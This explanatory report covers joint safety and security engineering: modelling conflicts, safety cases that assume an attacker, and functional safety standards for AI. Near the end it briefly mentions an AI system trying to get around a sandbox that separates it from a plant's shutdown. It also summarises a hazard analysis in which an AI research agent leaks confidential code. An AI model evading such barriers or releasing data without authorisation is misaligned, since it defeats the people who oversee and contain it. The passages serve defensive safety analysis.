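| Measures | Security patch for the safety controller, and validation of the shutdown after every software change |
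| Performance at stake | Feed valve closes within five seconds and fails at most 5 times in 1,000 demands |
| Decision | Block the vulnerable service now, and install the patch at the planned stop in March |
| Remaining risk | An intruder already inside the safety zone could still exploit the weakness |
| Owner | The plant manager, by name |
| Review | On 1 March, or at once if someone publishes an attack |

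Without a review date, a reasonable delay in patching can become permanent. The company also has to justify the remaining risk in its safety case.

### How well models detect conflicts

Of the 14 modelling methods that Kolb and colleagues surveyed, only five can fully represent all four relations: attack-fault trees, Bayesian networks, Event-B, the formal language Alloy, and BDMPs, which are fault trees whose components change state over time. None has a construct specifically for interactions between safety and security, so analysts have to model a conflict with general-purpose parts, such as a NOT gate that makes one accident possible when a door is locked and another when it isn't.

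A method that can represent a conflict may not be able to find one. An analyst who draws that NOT gate already knows about the conflict. In Alloy, an analyst describes the doors and locks, states that people can escape a fire and that burglars cannot enter, and has the software search for a counterexample. Any change that satisfies one statement then violates the other, which reveals the conflict even if nobody expected it. Conversely, Kolb and colleagues note that STPA-SafeSec may reveal conflicts although its model isn't designed to express them. A company could use one method to find conflicts and another to compare solutions. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism*, for instance, shows how to use BDMPs to make decisions when security requirements conflict with safety.

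There is little evidence about large systems. Kolb and colleagues found no large case studies, and the biggest attack-fault tree they list has 24 gates. *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems* (Mashkoor, Egyed and Wille, 2020) examined 95 publications from 1992 to 2018 and found many methods but no clear favourite. Only four covered all stages of development, and three of those did not try their approach in any application domain. Another 33 concentrated on requirements, 28 on architecture and only three on testing. Researchers have therefore paid least attention to the later stages, when conflicts such as the one over patching appear.

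### A joint requirements document for UK defence

*Cyber Security Advisory*, published on 4 November 2025, describes a trial in which one team analysed safety, security and human factors together. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) hired the team to extend CAIRIS, an open-source modelling tool, and try it on a case Dstl supplied, a phone plug-in for tracking drones that deliver ammunition, batteries and medicine to military units. The team had a month but spent only about a week on the requirements document. It contained 23 requirements on safety or human factors and only eight on security. It also listed 16 user requirements and ten that the team classed as key, supported by seven tasks, nine risks and seven failures from the analysis. Dstl then checked the document against considerations it had specified beforehand. Coverage was 100% for organisation, 69% for equipment,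 56% for information, 50% each for training, personnel and logistics, and zero for concepts and doctrine. Infrastructure did not apply. The 100% seems to rest on a single consideration, and even there the document didn't specify whether the operators were British or from partner forces. Dstl thought that more access to defence expertise, better time management and better quality checks could have raised coverage significantly.

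Most of its five recommendations respond to specific problems in the trial:

- **Pass on requirements that are out of scope.** The team wrote a requirement for the drone to detect false GPS signals, which a phone plug-in cannot meet but the drone's designers might need.
- **Discuss the problem before fixing the solution.** One requirement demanded AES-256 encryption or an equivalent, where users needed only to state what protection they wanted.
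- **Keep links between requirements and analyses consistent.** An engineer at another site couldn't use the tool, so colleagues put that engineer's contributions straight into the document, and some failures no longer matched the model.
- **State what skills the work needs.** Human factors and security experts sometimes understood "risk" differently.
- **Build first-line checks into the tools and working practices.** A mistake in one step can affect every later one.

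The recommendation to keep solutions out of requirements matters most for settling conflicts. A safety engineer who finds a required encryption algorithm too slow has to argue against security, but if the requirement states only who must not read the message, the safety and security engineers can look for a faster way to keep it confidential.

Thron and colleagues, who include members of the project team, report that the joint analysis revealed security controls that increased workload during urgent tasks. They say some of these would not have been evident without the human factors and safety work, and they created a class of "trade-off" requirements for such cases. These results are encouraging, but the paper gives no count of the conflicts, and no second team analysed the same case separately. The trial shows that one team can produce a joint document quickly, but not that a joint team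 finds more conflicts than two teams that compare their results.

### Should safety always take priority?

PERA's training module gives a rule for settling conflicts: "Security improvement must not deteriorate safety requirements". The rule works well when a security measure would obstruct a safety function and the security team has an alternative. For example, the screen lock can be resolved this way because a stop button without a password weakens security only slightly. The rule also rightly places the burden of proof on those proposing the security measure, since the delay from a lockout is certain and the attack it prevents may never happen.

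Applied literally, though, the rule can make people less safe. Suppose technicians could install the reactor's patch, already tested on a spare controller, by switching off the shutdown for two hours while the plant runs. Over a year, that adds

2 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.0002

to the average probability that the shutdown fails on demand. The total is then 0.0052, just above the permitted 0.005, so the rule forbids the patch. But leaving the weakness open might add 0.01 if there is 1 chance in 100 that an intruder uses it to disable the shutdown, about 40 times as much. The rule gives the wrong answer because the safety requirement counts only accidental failures. As *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for separate Chinese terms for safety and security, puts it, a security issue "may defeat a safety argument".

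A better rule would be that no security measure may increase the total risk of injury from accidents and attacks combined. Nobody can calculate that total precisely, but a rough comparison is often enough, as it is here. The engineers could also station someone at the feed valve during the two hours, which would remove most of the objection.

The choice is harder when a loss of secrecy could lead to injury later. The UK team's document included a requirement to wipe sensitive data if someone captures or tampers with a phone. A false alarm might erase the information a unit needs to collect its medicine, so the wipe seems to break the priority rule. But a captured phone that isn't wiped could reveal where the unit is. Engineers have to compare the risk of injury from each option, and might decide to wipe the phone but let the unit get the next delivery point from headquarters by radio.

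Attackers can also exploit a rule they know the plant will follow. If every fire alarm unlocks every door, an intruder can get in by setting off an alarm. The doors should still unlock, but a guard should go to the ones that lead to the safety controllers whenever the alarm sounds.

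## Writing a safety case that allows for an attacker

A plant that delays patching its safety controller has to justify the remaining risk. In many industries it does so in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2013, Bloomfield and colleagues listed military systems, offshore oil, rail transport and nuclear power among the fields that require one. Even if it is correct in every detail, a safety case based on the benevolent threat model may not show that the system is safe when an intruder is on the network.

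### Claims, arguments and evidence

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. If the drug is a strong painkiller, too high a rate can stop the patient's breathing. A small part of the pump's safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

- **Claim:** The pump delivers the drug within 5% of the set rate.
  - **Argument:** The rate depends only on the motor's speed and on the program that controls it. If both are right, so is the rate.
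    - **Claim:** The motor turns at the speed that the program commands.
      - **Evidence:** Measurements on 50 pumps at ten speeds.
    - **Claim:** The program commands the right speed.
      - **Evidence:** Test results for every rate a nurse can enter.

A claim is a statement about the system that could be false. Evidence is something an assessor can inspect, such as a test report. The argument explains why evidence or lower-level claims justify a higher-level claim. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described this structure in 1958, and safety engineers now draw it as boxes and arrows in notations such as Claims-Arguments-Evidence and Goal Structuring Notation.

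Attackers often undermine a safety case's argument without changing its evidence. For example, engineers may test a pump's program on a test bench and use the results to support a claim about a pump on a hospital ward. BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), a code of practice from the British standards body, calls this kind of step a substitution, because engineers replace a claim about the real system with one about a test system, where they have evidence. If someone loads a different program into the pump on the ward, the test results are still true but no longer support the claim about that pump.

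### The pump's case, claim by claim

Bloomfield and colleagues sketched the safety case of a device such as an infusion pump as engineers might have written it without thinking of attackers, and then went through it to see what security would change. In simplified form, the original case is:

- The pump's service is acceptable.
  - It is acceptable now.
    - The hospital has configured the pump correctly and trained its staff.
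    - The delivered pump matches the one that assessors evaluated.
    - The evaluated pump has the right safety properties, and the maker has dealt with its hazards and vulnerabilities.
  - It will stay acceptable.

The top-level claim takes the pump's surroundings for granted. The revised case needs an explicit threat model, which describes the attackers, their resources and any outside protection that the case relies on. The claim could then read, "The pump withstands anyone on the hospital network who has ordinary tools and a stolen password, provided that the firewall keeps out the internet." Stating these assumptions makes them easier for a reader to challenge. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest adding a claim about resilience, meaning how the pump adapts and recovers when an attack gets through. For example, it might sound an alarm and let a nurse set the rate by hand.

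They keep the original claim and add a second one, that the service does not help anyone attack the pump or other systems. A pump that gives every patient the right dose may still let an attacker into the hospital network, and from there to 500 other pumps.

The new case also covers confidentiality. The old case already covered the integrity and availability of the pump's commands, since wrong or missing commands harm patients, but it had little reason to mention confidentiality. Bloomfield and colleagues give two reasons to add it. Some information is valuable in itself, such as a control algorithm that a competitor would like to copy, and some helps an attacker, such as a service password read out of a second-hand pump. Only the password affects patients' safety, so the maker could leave the algorithm to a separate security document.

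The claims about configuration and training can keep their wording, but they need more detail under them. The version without an attacker covers mistakes, such as a nurse entering 50 instead of 5, and a second nurse who checks the rate will catch most of these. That check won't catch an intruder who changes the rate afterwards, so the hospital has to restrict who can alter the pump's settings, have someone independent check the changes, and train staff to report odd behaviour.

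Showing that the delivered pump matches the evaluated one is tricky even without attackers, because suppliers make "small" changes to digital products. A safety case that ignores attackers assumes that any difference is accidental. But an attacker in the supply chain may have introduced a difference deliberately and tried to hide it, so spot checks on a few typical pumps are no longer convincing.

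The claim about hazards and vulnerabilities may depend on a triggering condition being rare. Suppose the pump's program restarts on a malformed message that no other equipment on the ward ever sends. As with the blade's self-test, an attacker can trigger this condition at will by sending the message. The maker therefore has to rate each known weakness again and show that a failure in less critical software, such as the wireless module's, cannot affect the motor. New security functions also create hazards, such as the lockouts and delays described in the previous section. Bloomfield and colleagues extend the search for weaknesses from the product to its whole lifecycle, and suggest assigning each claim and piece of evidence to the organisation responsible for it.

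The last claim, that the service will stay acceptable, originally covered events such as component failures and changes in the environment. It now also has to cover preventing and responding to malicious events.

For some of these claims, Bloomfield and colleagues list matching measures from a US government catalogue of security controls. For the claim about configuration, for example, they list account management, separation of duties and "least privilege", which means giving people no more access than they need. This helps an assessor check compliance, but the case still needs test results to show that the measures work on this pump.

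### A smart device for a nuclear plant

In 2017, Bloomfield and colleagues applied the same thinking to "smart devices" in nuclear plants. These are instruments with a built-in microprocessor that the buyer can configure but not reprogram, such as radiation monitors, relays and turbine governors. To make the threat model concrete, they graded attackers by capability:

| Level | Attacker |
| --- | --- |
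| A | Has no access to the system and uses programs that others wrote |
| B | Has physical access but no special training, or unknowingly uses an infected computer |
| C | Has basic security skills, standard industry tools and public information, and can influence insiders with routine skills |
| D | Is an expert with customised tools, inside information and equipment to practise on |
| E | Is an expert who can also build large test beds, coordinate several attacks and influence expert insiders |

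They expect government agencies to advise on which attackers a plant must withstand. That seems right, because a company that makes relays cannot judge what a foreign state intends.

They also propose three ways to support the claim that the delivered device matches the evaluated one. The plant could buy at random or anonymously, so that a supplier doesn't know which device will go to a nuclear site. Assessors could test the devices that arrive. The maker could digitally sign the source code, so that later changes can be detected. However, a plant that needs forty specialised turbine governors can hardly buy them anonymously, and a signature can't expose changes made before signing. Testing the delivered devices is the strongest of the three, but assessors would need cheaper methods to repeat it for every unit.

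British assessors already audit a smart device's supplier in detail and analyse the device's code, so they have much of the access they need to assess its security. Even so, Bloomfield and colleagues expected security to require significant changes to how companies design such devices and how regulators assess them.

### Claims that expire

Evidence about security can lose its value even if the device doesn't change, whereas measurements of the motor's speed remain good evidence for years if nobody alters the motor or its surroundings. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with cryptographic hashes, short numbers computed from a file that let a maker check whether a pump contains the approved program. The check is secure only if nobody can create two different files with the same hash.

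SHA-1, a widely used hash function, dates from 1995. In February 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. From then on, a dishonest programmer with enough computing power could in principle prepare a harmless and a harmful program with the same hash, have the assessors approve the first and install the second. This weakened the support for the claim that delivered pumps match the evaluated one, even though the pumps had not changed.

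A claim such as "the pump withstands attackers up to level C" also becomes false if an expert turns a level D attack into a program that anyone can download, because people at level A can then use it. Nobody at the hospital will notice unless it is someone's job to check.

BSI recommends reviewing a case every year, and more often where threats change quickly. A calendar alone is not enough, for the same reason that fixed exchanges between the two teams are not. The case should also name the events that reopen it. For the pump, these might be:

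| Event | Claim to review |
| --- | --- |
| Someone publishes a tool that automates an attack | The pump withstands attackers up to level C |
| A supplier stops supporting the pump's operating system | The service will stay acceptable |
| The hospital connects the pumps to another network | The surroundings match the threat model |
| A pump fails and nobody can explain why | The maker has dealt with the pump's vulnerabilities |
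| A testing laboratory reports an intrusion | The evidence is trustworthy |

BSI's (2025) guide to joint safety and security cases also pairs the assumptions with indicators that a company can measure. For example, the hospital could count the pumps that still run unsupported software and reopen the case when the number passes a limit.

A review is useful only if the company can act on it. A smart device may sit in a part of a nuclear plant that technicians can seldom enter, and justifying the safety of an update may take longer than attackers need to exploit the flaw it fixes. According to BSI, an assurance case can run to thousands of pages, so claims that change quickly should go in a separate branch, where a patch does not require reviewing the rest of the case again.

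Bloomfield and colleagues also cite a useful design principle, that security should not depend on anything people cannot easily change. The principle could greatly affect safety equipment, which companies often expect to use for decades. The researchers suggest using different makes of device where possible and updating them in stages, so that one new attack is less likely to defeat all the devices at once and one bad patch will not disable them all.

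### Evidence that someone has tampered with

Safety standards already require engineers to justify their trust in software tools, because a tool may contain mistakes. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that an attacker could also make a tool insert malicious code into the product or withhold its findings.

Suppose the pump's maker uses a program that searches the source code for defects and misses one serious defect in ten. If a second program has the same miss rate and its misses are independent of the first's, the two together would miss about one in 100. But an intruder who wants to keep one particular defect only has to delete the line about it from each report, and needs access to only one server if both programs run there. Planting known defects to test the programs would not reveal this, since the intruder can leave the lines about planted defects in the reports. It would be better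 to run the second program outside the maker's control, for example at the assessor's office.

In 2017, Bloomfield and colleagues asked for an explicit claim that the evidence is trustworthy, which may need to be split into one claim for each organisation that supplies evidence. The pump's case might have separate claims for the chip supplier's test reports, the maker's code analysis and the laboratory's measurements. Each would explain who could have altered that evidence and who would notice.

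In 2013, the same research group was building a tool to collect evidence during development and automatically import it into a safety case. This saves work and avoids copying errors, but it also gives an intruder a single place from which to change what every reader of the case sees.

Records from use are evidence too. A maker might argue that 10,000 pumps have run for three years without a single attack. At Petro Rabigh, the engineers who investigated the Triton attackers' first shutdown put it down to a mechanical fault, so a safety case written that summer could have counted an attack as a hardware failure. Attackers also often delete or change logs, as BSI notes. "We have found no attacks" is therefore weak evidence unless the case explains how anyone would have found one. (Evidence is harder still to trust if the system under test can itself influence the results.)

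### Why "as low as reasonably practicable" becomes hard to show

British safety law generally requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company may leave out a further protection only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. Bloomfield and colleagues call it "problematical" to show this for security risks.

An invented calculation shows one reason. A group of hospitals could fit 1,000 pumps with a security module for £200,000. The pumps will last ten years, one successful attack would kill one patient, and the module would prevent it. The hospitals value preventing a death at £2 million. If they expect such an attack once in 100 years, the module is worth

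10 × 0.01 × £2,000,000 = £200,000,

which equals its cost, so they have to buy it. If they expect one in 10,000 years, it is worth only £2,000. The cost is then 100 times the benefit, and they can reasonably leave the module out. Nobody can say which of the two rates is closer to the truth, so the calculation supports whichever decision the hospitals prefer.

A protection may also reduce one risk and increase another, as the module would if it delayed the pump's alarm. BSI warns that such interactions often make ALARP more complicated to apply.

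Companies sometimes show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) by following recognised good practice. A UK Ministry of Defence document cites official guidance that accepts this when the risk to society is broadly acceptable and no individual or group faces a relatively high risk. The codes of practice must be up to date, though, and a code on cyber-attacks may soon become outdated.

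BSI's code suggests a partial solution. A company might estimate the risk from attackers up to a stated capability, assume that it cannot prevent attacks beyond that level, and prepare to keep people safe when one succeeds. The hospitals would then argue that their protection against level C attackers is as good as they can reasonably make it, and that nurses can take over by hand if a level E attacker gets in. This is easier to defend than a guessed rate of attack, but the argument depends mostly on the choice of level, so the hospitals should explain that choice as carefully as they would a tolerable accident rate.

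### One merged case or two linked ones

Bloomfield and colleagues revise a single case to cover both safety and security. They divide a claim such as "the system is safe and secure" into issues that concern only safety, only security, or both.

Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly of the University of York prefer separate safety and security arguments. They developed the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF), which other work has used to link IEC 61508 requirements to Common Criteria. In *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019), they argue that no unified method has been widely adopted because real projects are too complicated for one. Several major security patches may arrive in the time it takes to redo a joint analysis. Security teams are often much smaller than safety teams, so their members cannot attend every meeting. A single scale for both kinds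 of risk discards too much information about uncertainty.

Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the technical part of SSAF in five steps:

1. The two teams agree on goals, terms and the points at which they will exchange information.
2. Each team describes its own assurance process, including the gaps.
3. Each team writes its own argument.
4. The teams link individual items in one analysis to items in the other.
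5. When an item changes, they follow its links and update whatever depends on it.

For the pump, a security engineer might record that the wireless module accepts unsigned updates. A link would connect this record to the safety claim that the program commands the right speed. When somebody publishes a way to send such updates from the car park, the safety engineer can follow the link to find which claim to review.

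This works only for links that someone has thought of. If nobody connected the wireless module to the motor, the news about the car park stays in the security case and the safety case looks as sound as before. SSAF partly addresses this with a second argument about the people and the organisation, which could cover whether the security engineer had time to take part in the exchanges. Johnson's evaluation, which the thesis calls partial, found that the approach has "some utility" for modelling links between the two fields and finding organisational gaps. It did not measure how many links the teams missed.

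The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British network of safety engineers, has adopted the framework. Its March 2025 guidance, *Through-Life Co-Assurance of System Safety & Cyber Security*, addresses a lack of advice on structuring a joint argument and uses SSAF to build one. According to the club's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* page, the group was still working on separate guidance in mid-2025 about how to weigh a loss of safety against a gain in security, and had put its work on common terminology on hold.

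Two linked cases suit a hospital supplier that also has to protect patient records, since most of that work is unrelated to overdoses. They also let the supplier keep a safety case that regulators have already accepted. For a simple relay with one safety function, a single case is easier to read and has no links that someone could overlook. Either way, one person should sign the claim that the device is safe enough with attackers taken into account, because otherwise each team can approve its own case without anyone being responsible for the whole.

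### PAS 11281 and its 2026 revision

BSI's 2018 code of practice, PAS 11281, brought security-informed safety cases to road transport. It covers cars, roadside equipment, repair garages and digital services. It recommends that organisations produce an assurance case for anything relevant to safety, and that the case cover security threats from the first design to decommissioning. They should also obtain assurance material from suppliers and fit it into their own case. The recommendations use "should" throughout, so a company can depart from them if it can justify doing so.

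Bloomfield and Robert Stroud, who had proposed the method in 2013, helped write the code. The code's publication therefore shows that a steering group of companies and government bodies found the method acceptable, but it isn't independent evidence that the method works.

Stroud's *PAS 11281*, a presentation on the planned revision, compares the code with ISO/SAE 21434. (The title slide is dated June 2026, but the slides list a public review in October as upcoming, so the year was almost certainly 2025.) ISO/SAE 21434 covers losses other than injury but applies only to vehicles, while PAS 11281 covers only safety but applies to everything the vehicle depends on and gives specific advice on protections. A proposed interpretation document for UN Regulation 155 suggests that manufacturers may use PAS 11281, with other standards on claims, arguments and evidence, to justify their design decisions.

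The revised edition came out on 7 April 2026, according to a shop listing, technickenormy.cz's *PAS 11281:2026 Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026). BSI (2026) says it is meant to update the code and align it with other British standards for connected and self-driving vehicles. Under the division of work described on BSI's undated shop page for the code, *Connected automotive ecosystems*, security staff broadly identify the threat, the vulnerability and possible protections, while safety staff assess the consequences and manage the risk. BSI adds that the division is not fixed, since either side may discover something the other needs.

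The shop page excludes the security of the networks that carry messages to the vehicle, but BSI's description of the 2026 edition includes communication channels between vehicles and infrastructure. Under either scope, a carmaker whose emergency braking relies on warnings from roadside equipment will need a claim about the network in its safety case. It will have to get evidence for that claim from the network's operator or design the car to stay safe without the network.

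### Do such cases find problems?

The most famous safety case, for the British Nimrod aircraft, was a failure. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official review, found that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025).

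Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, puts confirmation bias first among the objections to safety cases in her mailing-list post *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014). People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias. Defenders of safety cases answer that strong, adversarial review can correct it. Leveson replied in the same discussion that review will not help when the methods of analysis are inadequate.

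Not everyone accepts that this counts against safety cases themselves. In a review of Leveson's earlier paper for the US Chemical Safety Board, Wilkinson found useful reminders of the limitations of safety cases but no proof that they do not work, and thought the paper gave Nimrod too much weight. Neither side has much data. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety researchers at York, write that there is little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases.

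There is even less evidence for safety cases that include attackers. The 2013 revision used a skeleton case for an imaginary device, and the nuclear paper discusses what assessors should look for without reporting how many problems they found. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety* still advises projects to collect experience in developing such cases. The 2013 revision shows that many ordinary safety claims depend on nobody interfering, which is a good reason to write those assumptions down. A proper test would give two teams the same pump with hidden weaknesses, have only one team write a case, and count the weaknesses each team found.

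Some researchers calculate how much confidence a safety argument deserves, but these calculations cannot fill the gap for now. According to a NASA report, there was little known evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice.

Leveson's objection becomes stronger when there is an attacker. A maker who wants to show that a pump is secure can commission a week of attack tests, find nothing and cite the result as evidence. A useful countermeasure is to give someone else enough time and access to argue seriously for the opposite claim, that an intruder can give a patient an overdose. The British government's guidance on security-informed safety includes advice on reviewing and challenging a case, according to Adelard's *CPNI publishes new security-informed safety page containing a range of useful guidance*.

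But the more people who can read a safety case, the more likely it is to reach an attacker. Johnson and Kelly warn that a transparent safety argument gives attackers a clear guide to the system's weaknesses. A maker that keeps the whole case secret, though, loses the outside criticism that might have exposed a mistake like Nimrod's. The pump's maker could publish the claims and the threat model, and show the detailed weaknesses only to outside reviewers who have agreed to keep them confidential.

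## Applying the methods to systems that contain AI

Suppose the maker of the blade machine adds a camera and a neural network to stop the blade when a hand comes near. Engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing out its rules. The maker chose one because nobody can write down exactly how a hand differs from a glove hanging on a hook, so an assessor has no complete specification to check the program against.

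ISO and IEC published a technical report on this problem, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), mature functional safety standards did not cover AI at the time, and some prohibited it. ISO and IEC also warn that a model will be wrong if its training data leaves out important cases, and that further training on common cases can make it miss rare ones. For example, a network trained on thousands of examples of bare hands may fail to detect an operator wearing black gloves.

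### Three technology classes

TR 5469 divides AI technology into three classes, according to whether engineers have methods for showing that it is safe enough.

| Class | Meaning | Example on the blade machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards | The C++ library that does the network's arithmetic |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that fill the gap | A network that recognises hands in a small, evenly lit area and stops learning before delivery |
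| III | Existing standards are not enough, and no known additional methods fill the gap | A general-purpose model that watches the whole workshop and decides when it is too dangerous to run the blade |

The C++ library example comes from TR 5469. The other two are invented, and assessors could disagree about how to classify them. For example, the hand-recognition network might also belong in class III if nobody could say how many kinds of glove the test images had to include.

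The class applies to each element, not the whole product. A supplier could truthfully advertise class I software because the arithmetic library qualifies, even though the network that decides whether to stop the blade does not. An element can also change class without being modified. For example, a class III network moves to class II if someone develops an adequate way to test it.

IEC uses these classes in the third edition of IEC 61508. The scope of the 2025 voting draft of Part 1 covers class I, and it covers class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, under which SILs can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A manufacturer could therefore sell a SIL 3 computer for running a class III model. The SIL would apply only to the computer, but a buyer might easily think that it also covered the model's decisions.

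Class III software seems to fall outside the standard, but the draft of Part 1 doesn't explicitly exclude it. The draft of Part 3, on software, doesn't resolve this either. In IEC's scope for that part, the item on AI lists all three classes in a row, and some words seem to be missing between them. Engineers should check the published text before assuming that class III software is in or out of scope.

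In the foreword to the Part 3 draft, IEC limits its requirements on AI, security and human factors to references to outside guidance. For class II, at least, the scope itself refers to TS 22440, whereas the references to IEC 62443 are only in notes.

### Three uses of AI

TR 5469 covers three ways of using AI:

- **Inside a safety function:** the camera and network stop the blade.
- **In equipment that a conventional safety function protects:** an AI controller regulates the reactor's feed, and an ordinary shutdown closes the valve if the pressure gets too high.
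- **As a design tool:** a language model writes the program for the blade's interlock.

The technical report covers only protective functions. It gives no method for AI used to make the equipment itself less dangerous, for example by designing a reactor that holds less solvent, or for AI used to write the warnings in the manual.

The amount of assurance an AI element needs depends on its influence over the safety function, so TR 5469 adds an example scale of usage levels.

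| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Part of the safety-related system | The network that stops the blade |
| B | Used only during development | A language model that writes the interlock's program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A feed controller that changes how often the shutdown has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer that forecasts the plant's electricity use |

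Levels A and B each have two sublevels, depending on whether the function can make decisions automatically. At levels A to C, engineers can use existing methods for class I but need additional requirements for class II. ISO and IEC knew of no adequate methods for class III at these levels in 2024. At level D, the existing standards are enough for all three classes.

Only level D allows a system to keep learning during use. The restriction is sensible because continued learning gradually makes the network different from the one engineers tested.

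A conventional safety function around an AI controller looks like the easiest arrangement to justify, since engineers already know how to assess the safety function. But the controller still affects how good that function has to be. The reactor's LOPA assumed that an ordinary controller raised the pressure once in ten years. If an AI controller did so once a year, the expected rupture rate before counting the shutdown would be

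1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year.

The highest acceptable probability that the shutdown fails on demand would then be

(5 × 10⁻⁷) ÷ (1 × 10⁻³) = 5 × 10⁻⁴,

or 5 failures in 10,000 demands, which is SIL 3 instead of SIL 2. With a class III controller, the engineers may have no good evidence for either rate. Read strictly, TR 5469 then gives them no adequate method, because a controller that changes the demand on the shutdown is at level C however good the shutdown is.

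They could try to move the controller to level D by limiting what it can do. For example, a mechanical stop on the feed valve could keep the flow too low for any controller command to raise the pressure to a dangerous level. The plant would lose some production, but the safety team would no longer have to predict the controller's behaviour.

The separation also has to hold against an attacker. TR 5469 mentions a "sandbox" or a "hypervisor", which are software barriers between programs on one computer. An intruder who breaks through the barrier could use the AI controller's access to reach the shutdown, so the security team should examine the barrier as carefully as a conduit between two zones. (A strategic system might also try to get around the barrier itself.)

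### Requirements still in preparation

TR 5469 sets no requirements, so ISO and IEC are writing TS 22440 to supply them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as requirements that engineers are to apply, together with functional safety standards, to the same three uses. According to BSI's page on the proposal, TS 22440 is needed because existing general standards don't fully cover AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt.

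TS 22440 began as a single document. On 6 May 2024, the joint ISO and IEC committee deleted that project and registered Part 1 as a new one. Part 3, which contains examples, reached the committee-draft stage, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. If the new edition of IEC 61508 comes out before TS 22440 is complete, that edition's scope will include class II software without all the requirements meant to go with it.

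The reorganisation may have reduced the coverage of security. ISO/IEC's scope for the deleted project included general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. DIN's summary of Part 1 does not mention these considerations, although they may have moved to another part. For now, a maker should not assume that the safety specification will cover protecting the hand-recognition network against tampered training images.

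Car makers already have a specification for AI. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour from three sources, listed in ISO (2024)'s scope. The examples here are for an automatic braking system that uses a neural network to recognise obstacles:

- **Output insufficiencies:** the network takes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle.
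- **Systematic errors:** a programmer loads the camera images upside down.
- **Random hardware errors:** a failing memory chip changes one of the network's numbers.

Engineers use the specification alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which covers functions that perform too poorly to be safe even when nothing is broken. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which includes a case study of AI that estimates a battery's charge, recommends first deciding which parts can stay under ISO 26262 and which need PAS 8800. The engineers then give the AI system its own safety requirements. The system may not meet them because suitable training data is hard to find, because it works badly in new conditions, or because there is too little evidence. If so, the engineers have to revise the safety concept of the larger system. For the braking function, they might add the radar check that also guards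 against false braking requests.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a lifecycle under PAS 8800 that starts with the safety argument and requirements, before data management and model development. This is a good order because engineers can use a claim such as "the network recognises bridge shadows in low sun" to decide which images to collect.

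None of the three sources in the scope is an attack. An attacker could put a sticker on the back of a lorry to make the network detect an obstacle, the same wrong output that the shadow causes. A safety team might reasonably treat both as output insufficiencies, but the sticker also belongs in the TARA because an attacker chooses where and when it appears.

ISO has begun turning PAS 8800 into a full international standard. On 7 October 2026, it registered projects for the first two parts, on definitions and general requirements, according to ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. The general requirements will apply to any AI technology, and later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning. ISO also started a technical report in June 2026 on applying PAS 8800 to automotive examples. Both efforts are at an early stage, so PAS 8800 is still the document to use.

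### STPA for an AI agent inside a company

Analysts can start STPA, which examines commands and feedback, without a failure rate or a description of a neural network's inner workings. They can ask which commands would be dangerous even if they cannot explain why a model would give them. This makes STPA attractive for AI, and two 2025 studies tried it on advanced systems.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analysed an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. The agent is a language model that can answer questions and carry out tasks such as running experiments. The loss Mylius chose to study was the unauthorised release of the company's confidential code. The system boundary enclosed the whole company, so the control structure included staff, the agent, the software that checks the agent's work and the company's files.

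Mylius took 18 hazards from an assumed threat model and examined one of them, listing unsafe control actions and working out loss scenarios for four of those actions. In one scenario, staff notice a problem but delay shutting down the agent because of commercial pressure to finish the work. In another, a software bug stops a command from taking full effect, and nothing confirms whether it worked. A plant manager could put off a shutdown for the same reason, and the tank's inlet valve could stay open after a command to close it, so neither scenario depends on an unusual theory of AI.

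Mylius compared the results with a published sketch of a safety case for the same situation and concluded that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. The comparison is weak evidence because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius did not count the additional causes and accepts that other structured methods might have found them too. The study did not examine a real company's system and left out pre-deployment testing. Mylius recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

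The study also shows how to build a safety case from the results. A claim that the system is safe to use rests on claims that the company prevents each loss. Those rest on claims about hazards, control actions and scenarios, which are in turn supported by evidence that particular protections are in place. If a protection changes, an engineer can trace which claims depend on it, as with the links in SSAF.

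The amount of work required is also unclear. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that, if caught earlier, would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. This is encouraging for so little work, but the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, not an advanced AI agent.

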